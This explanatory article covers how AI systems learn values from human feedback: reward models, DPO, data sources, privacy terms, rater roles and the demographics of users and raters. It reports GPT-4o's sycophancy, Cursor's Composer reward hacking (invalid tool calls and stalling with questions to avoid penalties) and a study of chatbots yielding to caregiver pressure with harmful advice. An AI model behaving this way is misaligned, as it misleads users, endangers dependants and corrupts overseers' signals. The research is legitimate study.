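# Learning values from the people an AI system happens to interact with

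## How does an AI system learn values from people?

Learning values from human feedback means training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, so that it learns to give answers those people approve of. Developers use it on the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, after the models have learned to predict text. "Values" here includes both large and small matters, such as when to refuse a request, how to handle a contested political question, and how bluntly to tell someone that their business plan is bad.

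The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that deploys it in a product. Often one company does both. The interaction sample is the group of people whose behaviour or feedback reaches training because they used, rated or attacked the system. The target population is the group whose values the system ought to reflect, including some people who may never use it. How well an interaction sample can stand in for a target population depends partly on how training uses each judgement.

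### Why developers do not simply write the values down

Developers do write rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a long published description of intended behaviour. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes a "constitution", a set of principles used to guide Claude's training and judge its outputs. One principle is to choose the response most respectful of everyone's privacy.

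Written rules cannot cover every case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs something like case law to fill the gaps. What counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context, and making a model more intelligent does not settle which trade-off between values it should make.

There is also a technical obstacle, because training needs a number to increase or decrease and nobody can write a formula that measures how tactful an answer is. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats people's preferences as a proxy for that missing formula. The proxy works because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. For example, someone who can't write a decent letter of condolence can usually pick the better of two.

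### From judgements to a reward model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of training. The company takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

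Much of the data behind such scores is preference data. In the standard set-up, a rater, paid or unpaid, sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a five-point or eight-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between the two answers before training. Strong and slight preferences then count the same. The choice is also relative, so one answer is recorded as better even when both are wrong.

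A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model itself, altered to output a single number r for an answer to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts the gap into a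 probability.

Suppose 100 raters compare a with b and 70 pick a. The best fit is a gap of about 0.85 between the two answers' scores, because σ(0.85) is about 0.70. The gap would be the same whether all 100 people found the answers nearly equal and leaned slightly towards a, or 70 firmly wanted a and 30 firmly wanted b. The formula has no term for who made the comparison, so it can't distinguish disagreement between people from individual uncertainty. Each comparison also carries equal weight unless the developer decides otherwise, so a person who submits a thousand has a thousand times the influence of a person who submits one.

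Bradley–Terry also assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course materials, explains that fully describing how people might rank M items takes on the order of M! parameters, and that the assumption reduces this to M. The materials also give counterexamples from peer review, in which one exceptional submission makes a decent one look mediocre and a tired reviewer is less tolerant than a fresh one.

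### From a reward model to a changed system

For any prompt, the system in training assigns a probability π(y) to each possible answer y. Researchers call this assignment the policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates, because its scores are unreliable for answers unlike any that raters have seen.

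The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can be rewritten as −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best choice of π is π*.

The trained system takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. In the 70–30 example, suppose the reference model gives a and b equal chances. If β is 1, the optimal policy gives a 70% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.25, it gives a about 97% of the time, and b, which 30% of raters preferred, only about 3% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but in general a low β makes the system give nearly everyone the answer the majority prefers.

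Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the optimum for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When two such rewards go into the Bradley–Terry formula, the Z terms cancel, and the loss for a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l becomes

−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

The comparisons now adjust the model directly. The reference policy still matters. Stanford points out that if a developer built it from past data, it also gives the most weight to whoever produced most of that data.

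A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries less information than a comparison between two answers, because it judges only one. A developer can train a model to predict approval and use the prediction as a reward, or use a method designed for single verdicts, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. This method makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely relative to the reference policy, using a baseline in place of a second answer.

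### Where the judgements come from

Paid raters are the classic source of human preference data. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. A developer hires a specialist vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions, and receives the data in weekly batches. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. Developers usually need to buy data more than once, because comparisons are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

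Users supply judgements when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers shown side by side. OpenAI added a thumbs signal to the reward for its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Unlike in much paid rating work, the user who judges the answer also asked the question. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the open question of whether developers should separate those roles to avoid sycophancy.

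An AI system can learn from people's behaviour instead of their explicit judgements. A product can record whether someone keeps using it, accepts a suggestion or sends an irritated follow-up. These signals are plentiful but hard to interpret, because behaviour depends on circumstances as well as on what a person thinks. Stanford calls this the inversion problem. In its example, a long, careful review of a scientific paper may reflect the reviewer's expertise or just a light teaching load. Similarly, continued use of a chatbot may reflect satisfaction or the lack of an alternative.

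Public voting sites collect comparisons outside any one developer's product. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors compare answers from two models and can declare a tie. The site ranks models by these votes, which can affect training indirectly if a developer picks the version of its model that ranks best.

Surveys and deliberative groups (people who learn about a question and discuss it before judging it) tend to influence an AI system indirectly, through its written rules. OpenAI reports changes to its Model Spec after feedback forms, public criticism and efforts to gather democratic input, which include its public survey.

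Developers combine all these sources. OpenAI's listed reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, as well as whether users like it. The influence of users' preferences therefore depends on how much weight the developer gives them.

### Training changes the model for everyone, memory for one user

A chatbot can remember a user's preferences without its model having learned anything. Many products keep notes on a user and feed them to an unchanged model along with the next question, so a chatbot told to stop using exclamation marks may still comply a week later. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes drawing "personalized insights" from past chats. OpenAI also treats memory as a feature of the product, separate from the model.

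The controls are also separate, so a person can allow either use without the other. OpenAI puts memory and model improvement under different headings in ChatGPT's settings, and Microsoft lets users of its Copilot chatbot make separate choices about personalisation and training.

Memory and training also differ in how many people a mistake affects and whether anyone can undo it. A bad memory distorts one person's answers, and deleting the chat behind it stops Gemini from using that chat to personalise answers. Training on the same chat can alter answers for people who never took part in it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* says that switching training off keeps a user's stored chats out of future training runs but doesn't change models that have already learned from them.

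### What developers' terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concludes that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its written policies don't mention this and the finding comes from a notice inside its Nova chatbot.

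Anthropic had been the exception, using chats only from people who opted in. It ended this in August 2025 with its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* and gave existing users until 8 October to choose. Anthropic presents the setting as a user choice, while King and colleagues class it as training by default with an opt-out. In *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, Barrett (2026) reported in September that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations by default. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found Google's default still in place on 8 November.

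People who pay for a subscription can still be in the data. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists the free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans as sharing data by default, while business and education plans do not. Anthropic's consumer terms also don't cover its commercial customers. So a lawyer who uses a chatbot through a firm's account will usually be absent from the interaction sample, but may be included when asking about a holiday from a personal account.

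Among people who opt out of training, only those who rate answers can still have their conversations used for it. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if a person who has opted out rates an answer thumbs up or down. When Google's main setting is off, feedback still includes up to the last 24 hours of chats, which Google may use to develop its machine-learning technologies. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to keep a rated conversation for up to five years and train on it. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok chatbot, also reserves the right to train on feedback from people who have opted out.

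Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on people's exchanges with Meta AI in Europe and provide a form for objecting. It said it had trained this way in other regions since launch.

| Developer | Ordinary consumer chats | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Used by default | Setting or privacy portal; temporary chats |
| Google (Gemini) | Used by default for adults with personal accounts | Turn off "Keep Activity"; temporary chats |
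| Anthropic (Claude) | Used if the user allows it; on by default according to King and colleagues | Setting; incognito chats |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Used by default according to King and colleagues | Setting |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Used | Objection form in the EU |
| xAI (Grok) | May be used | Setting; private chats; no opt-out in some regions for people who are not logged in |
| Amazon (Nova) | May be used, according to the notice King and colleagues found | None specified in May 2025 |

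### Products that learn continually from live use

Most chatbots change in steps. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, each with fresh training. The company behind the code editor Cursor updates its models much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor gives users a version of its coding model Composer, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. For Tab, its autocomplete model, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next step.

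Jackson and colleagues report modest gains for Composer 1.5. The model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward.

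Cursor's researchers argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users have work to finish and will complain. This is plausible for broken commands, but the argument is weaker for problems that drive people away, because programmers who abandon the product stop sending complaints.

### What developers do not disclose

Terms of service state what a company may do with a chat, but they seldom specify whether a given conversation became text for a model to imitate, a prompt for later training exercises or a judgement about an answer. By King and colleagues' count, the policies of only two of the six developers, Anthropic and Google, named user feedback as a source of training data in May 2025. Even when a user chooses between two answers shown side by side in a chatbot, the developer may use that choice only to compare two versions of a model, not to train either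 one.

OpenAI names the kinds of reward signal it uses but does not publish their weights, although it acknowledges that the weights shape the resulting behaviour. Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies knows how much the latest systems rely on human judgements versus judgements by other AI models. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Outsiders also know little about who the paid raters are, or how their working conditions affect their choices.

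## What makes a group of people the wrong one to learn from?

Whether a group of raters is the wrong one to learn from depends on what the developer wants to learn. Fifty hospital pharmacists are a poor sample of the public but a good group to ask about the dose of a blood thinner. Their training doesn't qualify them to decide whether a chatbot should swear. Selection bias arises when who enters the data is related to what the data should measure, so nobody can identify it without knowing what the raters' answers are meant to measure. Even a published list of every rater's age, country and job would not be enough to show whether the developer had asked the wrong people.

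### Three jobs a rater might be doing

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgements train a language model. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or have the authority to decide the matter as representatives of a larger population.

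When a designer disagrees, good evidence gives her a reason to change her mind, while a legitimate authority gives her a reason to comply even if she still thinks the decision was silly.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the prompt "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?", which is close to one of Coyne's examples. One answer says that Joe Biden won. The other declines to take a position and points to official sources. Of the raters, 70 prefer the plain answer and 30 prefer the refusal.

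If the raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, the right answer is the one company policy favours. The 30 raters who preferred declining were wrong if the policy is to answer plainly, and the 70 who preferred a plain answer were wrong if the policy is to decline. In the second case, the designers can simply discard the 70 raters' judgements.

If the developer is using raters to find out who won the 2020 election, a rater who denies that Biden did is mistaken, however many others agree. The developer should instead ask people who know how states count and certify votes. But if it wants to know what Americans would like a chatbot to do, the 70–30 split is the finding, and the 30% aren't mistaken. The developer would be in error if a skewed sample led it to report 70% when the true share is 55%.

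If the raters have authority, a 70–30 split among them is a vote that the 70 have won. The only possible errors are then in the procedure, such as when the selection of raters missed half the country or a designer quietly removed people for voting the wrong way. Coyne argues that raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

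| Role of the raters | Question for them | Whom to ask | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Which answer fits company policy? | People who have absorbed the policy | Departing from what the designers would say |
| Evidence about a fact | Is it true that Biden won? | People with relevant knowledge | A false judgement |
| Evidence about a community | What would most people here want? | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | A wrong estimate of the community's views |
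| Authority | Should the chatbot answer or decline? | A random, representative group | An unfair draw, or interference with the result |

A reward model can't tell these cases apart, because all it receives is the 70–30 split.

Coyne assigns the election question to authority, because a chatbot's refusal to answer it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. That is persuasive about whether the chatbot should refuse, but not about who won, since no panel could make it true that Biden lost. These two questions need different people, which fits Coyne's main recommendation to split rating into separate dimensions and collect ratings for each from the group suited to it. Rating medication doses requires knowledge and rating offensiveness requires judging community standards, while the designers may choose the chatbot's tone themselves.

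Coyne argues that when the public is the right source of evidence about harm, a wide range of raters matters more than a representative sample, because outsiders often can't foresee how something will hurt a particular group. A developer worried about bad advice to wheelchair users should include far more wheelchair users among its raters than their share of the population would suggest.

In practice developers mix the roles. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to match their own preferences. When choosing raters, they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. That makes sense if raters are meant to extend a designer's judgement, but it would make a panel unrepresentative. Yet the researchers told raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standards.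 Some raters may have guessed at company policy while others followed their own consciences, in which case the data would mix the two.

A company may also be tempted to hire people because they agree with it and present the result as the public's values. Doing so shifts responsibility for the company's own choices onto its raters, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

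Giving raters authority leaves open whom they should represent. For example, raters who judge answers about American elections might also need to represent the people in Nairobi and Lyon who ask chatbots about them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines proposals to have AI act on society's combined ethical views and finds that designers must make three choices. They must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them when they conflict (aggregation), for instance by majority vote or by giving extra weight to strong feelings.

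Baum illustrates standing with a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. Faster driving saves them time, but most of the pollution affects other people. One study that Baum cites found a 13% variation in energy efficiency per mile depending on how the car is programmed. Even if the developer recorded every occupant of every car, with no sampling error, the car would still learn from the wrong group if it was meant to reflect everyone it affects.

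How an AI system measures values can change what it learns, even when the right people are in the data. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that logs her speed will learn to drive fast, while a car that asks how she thinks she ought to drive will learn to save energy. Either result could be considered her real view. The same problem appears in research on how much people discount future gains and losses. A review of 41 studies reported rates from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Some of the spread comes from differences in what people were valuing, but Baum attributes much of it to the method of measurement. Someone can also manipulate people's values before they are measured, a risk Baum (2024) discusses in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*.

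Designers cannot leave the question of who should count entirely to the AI, because a system that consults people about it has to begin by consulting someone. Baum points out that women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum concludes that learning values from people is less of an alternative to choosing values than it appears. A designer who decides that future generations count has settled a large moral question, whether by writing a rule or by listing whom to consult. This weakens the claim that learning from people is neutral. The two approaches still differ, because a designer who chooses only whom to ask leaves many of the answers open.

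### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

The fast-driving environmentalist also raises the question of what the developer wanted to measure. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a plan to lose ten kilos before a wedding in three weeks.

- **Instructions:** he gets a plan to lose ten kilos, whatever it does to him. Gabriel compares this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold.
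- **Expressed intentions:** the chatbot works out that he wants to fit into a suit and stay well enough to attend.
- **Revealed preferences:** he skips the sensible plans and saves the crash diets, so he gets crash diets.
- **Informed preferences:** he gets what he would choose if he understood the risks and reasoned well.
- **Interests:** he gets what is good for him, whether or not he would ever agree.
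- **Values:** the chatbot does what it morally ought to do, by the standards of an individual or a society. This matters more if the diet is for his fourteen-year-old daughter.

Clicks and ratings mostly show revealed preferences, and Gabriel gives several reasons not to treat those as final. The same behaviour is consistent with many different goals. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction. Some of their preferences concern how other people should live, and a few are malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little may not ask for much. For example, someone used to being brushed off by officials may give five stars to a mediocre answer about a housing benefit.

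Better information doesn't remove all of these problems, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. People's interests are a more reliable guide than what they want, and Gabriel treats avoiding harm to those interests as a rough limit on acceptable AI. But interests don't settle trade-offs between people. Stealing, for example, may be in someone's interest even though they have no right to do it.

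The best source of information depends on the item on the list. Only the man can say what he meant, but a doctor may know more about his interests than he does. Neither has an obvious right to decide alone what the chatbot ought to do for his daughter. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

"Values" is the least precise item on the list. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's account is hard to put into practice, and instead defines values as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are merely a means to something else. A researcher can then ask someone about a real decision and what mattered in it, which is a better survey question but leaves open whom to survey.

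### What people would want after reflection

The most ambitious answer to the faults of revealed preferences is to learn what people would want if they had thought properly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

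Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to all humankind. An AI far more capable than humans would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. A muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a clear, strong one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes never converged, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

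Nobody knows how to extrapolate what humanity would want on reflection. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later defence of the idea, calls it far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at building such a machine. As an ideal, it still helps identify two faults in learning values from a system's users. Their clicks may not reflect what they would want on reflection, and most of humanity is not among them. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

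Baum objects that somebody must first choose whose wishes to extrapolate. If the starting group is living humans, animals and future generations count only as much as those humans would come to care about them. Reflection also may not improve people's views. The philosopher David Benatar concluded through reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum suspects that Benatar's views were better before he did that reasoning.

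Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in 2004: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He replied that the starting group could correct itself, for example by voting to include chimpanzees. The later defence of starting with everyone now alive is that this is the simplest choice rival parties could accept without fighting over control. The group includes small children and uncontacted tribes, because ignoring powerless living people would be unfair and because they will live in the resulting future. It leaves out other mammals, on the grounds that humans who would care about them after reflection can protect them.

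Baum has the stronger argument here. A line that the negotiating parties can accept helps keep the peace among them, but it protects a pig only as far as they sympathize with it. A self-correcting group may well expand, but whether it does depends on who was in it at the start.

### The case for putting users first

Users do not fit Coyne's roles well, because nobody trained them in company policy, selected them for their knowledge or drew them by lot. Their main claim to be heard is that they have to live with the answer. A user who sends a letter or runs code that an AI wrote bears the result, while a paid rater does not. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. If an answer affects only the user who asked for it, a stranger's taste is a poor reason to overrule that user's.

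Users also know needs of their own that a rater can only guess. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) examines WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and finds a wider range of requests than in existing preference datasets. Some people wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice. Others kept asking for analogies. A rater comparing two explanations of a stranger's algebra problem can't know which kind of explanation that person prefers.

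A programmer who uses the code finds out whether it works, and Cursor's frequent updates draw on this kind of reaction. A rater who judges the same code by reading it may miss a fault that appears only when it runs.

The feedback itself is often poor. *Feedback by Design* (2026) uses interviews with 16 people to identify barriers that discourage users from giving chatbots high-quality feedback. To limit the effect of careless clicking, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive each user is when comparing two answers, then filtering out casual responses before training. This may clean up the data but narrow the group, since people with the time to read two long answers carefully may not want the same things as people in a hurry.

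A more serious problem is that the argument from consequences supports a user's claim over the answers they receive, while training changes everyone's answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models, and finds that people define even an apparently shared value such as truthfulness in conflicting ways. People also openly disagree about how strict a chatbot's guardrails should be. A user who wants looser guardrails has a fair claim to a personal setting, within limits that protect others, but a much weaker claim to loosen them for a stranger. The case for putting users first therefore supports memory and personal settings more strongly than it supports training a shared model.

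### People who bear the consequences but never ask

Unlike other users, people who are affected by a chatbot's answers but don't use it can't give feedback. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter explaining why he is keeping a tenant's deposit, and gives the letter a thumbs-up because it is intimidating. The tenant has to deal with the letter but can't rate it.

More users would not solve this. Even if every tenant in the country had a chatbot, the landlord would still rate the landlord's letter, and the tenant could rate only the reply. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on the wishes of a single human operator, and argues that people need to agree on principles together so that some do not simply impose their views on others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly asks whether developers should consider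 only the user or also the goals and well-being of other people.

Children have little say in what AI systems learn, though by Baum's figure about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Google's default training on Gemini chats, for example, covers only adults. Baum suggests that excluding children may not matter greatly as long as their parents have standing, because parents care deeply about them. But parents who love a baby can still be wrong about its medicine.

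Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested how chatbots respond when someone asks for advice on behalf of a child, an older parent or an animal. They wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidelines and professional reference materials. After the chatbot's first answer, a simulated caregiver either asked neutral follow-up questions or pressed for worse treatment, for up to five exchanges. Among cases that a model had first answered properly, the share that ended in inappropriate advice was 10 to 51 percentage points higher under pressure than after neutral questions, across six models. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share was 19% after neutral questions and 70% under pressure. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's spit-up while still objecting on clinical grounds.

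The researchers also compared older patients asking for themselves with adult children asking on their behalf. The same bad request raised the failure rate by 35 points when it came from the patient and by 33 when it came from the son or daughter, and the difference was well within chance. A son has no right to choose worse care for his mother, though she arguably has a right to choose it for herself. Yet when the simulated son or daughter pressed for worse care, the models' replies seldom included a question about what the patient wanted. Such a question appeared in about 13% of the replies where the advice first went wrong and in 18% of the final replies where it stayed sound.

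These percentages probably overstate the effect. An AI judge scored the conversations, and on a subset it found that pressure raised failures by 47 percentage points, while two medical trainees found increases of 20 and 17. The experiment also doesn't show that training on users' approval caused the behaviour, but it does show why approval would be a bad guide here, since a parent who gets the medicine they asked for is likely to click thumbs-up.

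A baby needs someone else to speak for it, which Baum calls measurement by proxy. This may be the only option for people not yet born. With animals, researchers can also observe behaviour and scan brains, though the results are hard to interpret. The usual proxy for a baby is a parent, who in these conversations is also the user. Mishra and colleagues told the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. In the children's cases, when the caregiver both pressed for worse treatment and made an emotional or practical appeal, this instruction cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 57% to 42%.

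## How do users and paid raters differ from the public?

People's judgements reach training only after several stages of selection, each of which can introduce bias. A user has to start using a chatbot, leave the training setting on, and choose to rate an answer. Paid raters usually come through a vendor or an online piecework website.

### People who use chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 49% of American adults use chatbots. Use differs most by age, with 66% of adults under 30 using chatbots but only 23% of those aged 65 and over. Since the older group is a little over a fifth of the adult population, it makes up only about a tenth of users. Use also differs by income, at 41% of lower-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults. Among English-speaking Asian Americans the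 share is 70%, compared with 46% to 49% among White, Black and Hispanic adults. Republicans and Democrats are equally likely to use chatbots.

Men and women are also nearly level, at 50% and 47%. Two years earlier the gap was 11 points. But 27% of men use chatbots daily, compared with 20% of women, so men may still supply more of the data.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a much higher total. In May, 65% of American adults said they had used a language model in the past week, which is more than the share who told Pew they had ever used one. Three months of growth can hardly explain that difference. The two surveys probably differ in whom they reached or in how people understood the questions.

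Any one developer's users are a narrower sample. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 6% use Claude. ChatGPT's American users are also changing quickly. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* found that use among people aged 30 to 49 rose from 21% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, close to the 61% of adults under 30. Among those 65 and over, it rose from 4% to 19%.

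Developers' records cover the rest of the world, but it is easier to count messages in them than people. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, analysed usage from the chatbot's launch to mid-2025. Among adults who had given their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages. According to United Nations University's summary of the study, growth was especially fast in countries with a GDP per person between $10,000 and $40,000. Men outnumbered women among early users, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) attributes over half of consumer usage to people with typically feminine names. Women still tend to ask more for writing and practical guidance, and men more for technical help, so even if the numbers of men and women were equal, they would judge different kinds of answers.

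Adults under 30 are the heaviest chatbot users in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, but they are also the most pessimistic about AI, with 48% expecting it to harm society and 14% expecting it to help. A sample of users therefore doesn't consist only of people who are enthusiastic about AI.

Chatbot users may worry less about privacy than the public does. Six in ten non-users give lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, followed by concerns about data privacy and accuracy. If a developer asks only its users how carefully a chatbot should treat personal details, it leaves out people who stayed away because of privacy concerns, so the answers may understate how much the public cares about privacy.

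### What non-users want help with

In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) asked what developers miss by learning from current users. They defined non-adopters as people who never use chat models or use them only once every couple of months, and adopters as people who use them at least a few times a week. They interviewed 23 non-adopters, aged 20 to 67, in nine American states. They then surveyed 136 non-adopters and 94 adopters through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies.

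Survey respondents chose the three tasks that mattered most to them. Non-adopters were over four times as likely as adopters to choose physical tasks, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Adopters more often chose writing and reading, creative work, and finding their way around technology.

More than half of the interviewees brought up domestic work, including the mental effort of coordinating other people. Several wanted help with insurance, immigration or pensions that took account of their circumstances. One had spent almost two years looking for a dentist and blamed the online booking systems. Another had abandoned a nursing degree because they were uncomfortable with computers. Someone kept offline by a problem like this produces no chat logs about it.

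These are differences in needs, which are not quite the same as differences in values. A person who cares for a disabled relative might ask a chatbot different questions than a programmer would and still prefer the same answers. The study does show that users' conversations are a poor guide to which questions developers should collect judgements on.

The sample also limits how far the results generalise. In the survey, women were 30% less likely than men to be adopters, while age made little difference. Gottfried and colleagues found almost the reverse in a sample designed to represent the country. A likely explanation is that 70-year-olds who do paid surveys online are not typical of their age group. The survey also found that people with professional degrees or doctorates were nearly three times as likely to be adopters as people without a two-year degree. This gap is easier to believe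 because it fits the national gap by income.

Nationally, about seven in ten people who don't use chatbots say they are unlikely to start within a year, and fewer than a third give not knowing how as a major reason. Growing adoption may therefore take a long time to bring the missing half of the public into developers' data. Zhou and colleagues argue that many non-adopters would use chatbots if they were easier to learn, and one of their interviewees was still waiting for a younger sister to show her how. But people who agree to an hour's interview about chatbots are probably more curious about them than other non-users are.

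### People who allow training on their chats

There is far less evidence about who opts out of training. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out, along with business and education accounts. Their figures therefore describe well the people ChatGPT can learn from by default, but can't show how those people differ from users who opted out.

Concern about privacy is again the most likely difference between users who change their settings and users who don't. About seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expect it to become more secure, so the worry is too common to be confined to people who change their settings. Many worried users presumably never find the setting, which would make the two groups more alike than if every user had chosen deliberately.

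Excluding business accounts probably matters most for educated people in well-paid professional jobs, who are the most likely to use ChatGPT for work. On the consumer plans, 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

### People who vote without pay

Little is publicly known about people who click a thumbs-up, so the best-documented volunteers are those on voting sites such as Arena. Even so, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe Arena's voters as anonymous and self-selected, so their ages, jobs and politics are largely unknown. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial disagreement between groups of Arena voters over which of two models is better.

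The French government runs a voting site, partly because so little public preference data is in French. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up much like Arena's. Visitors can also react to individual messages and afterwards see an estimate of the energy the models used. Between October 2024 and February 2026 the site collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the prompts were in French, compared with 1.5% of conversations in one large dataset from Arena's founders.

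Changing the language did not remove the self-selection. Termignon and colleagues say that their users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and universities reinforces this. Science, technology and education account for about 32% of prompt topics. A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026, which could make the votes more representative of French students than of the French public.

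The site asks for no account and records no age, occupation or region. This protects privacy and makes it easy to take part, but it also means nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population. Visitors know the site may publish their prompts, so they tend not to use it for confidential work. Some also come to test the models rather than to get something done, and may reward clever replies to trick questions over useful replies to dull ones.

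### People hired to rate

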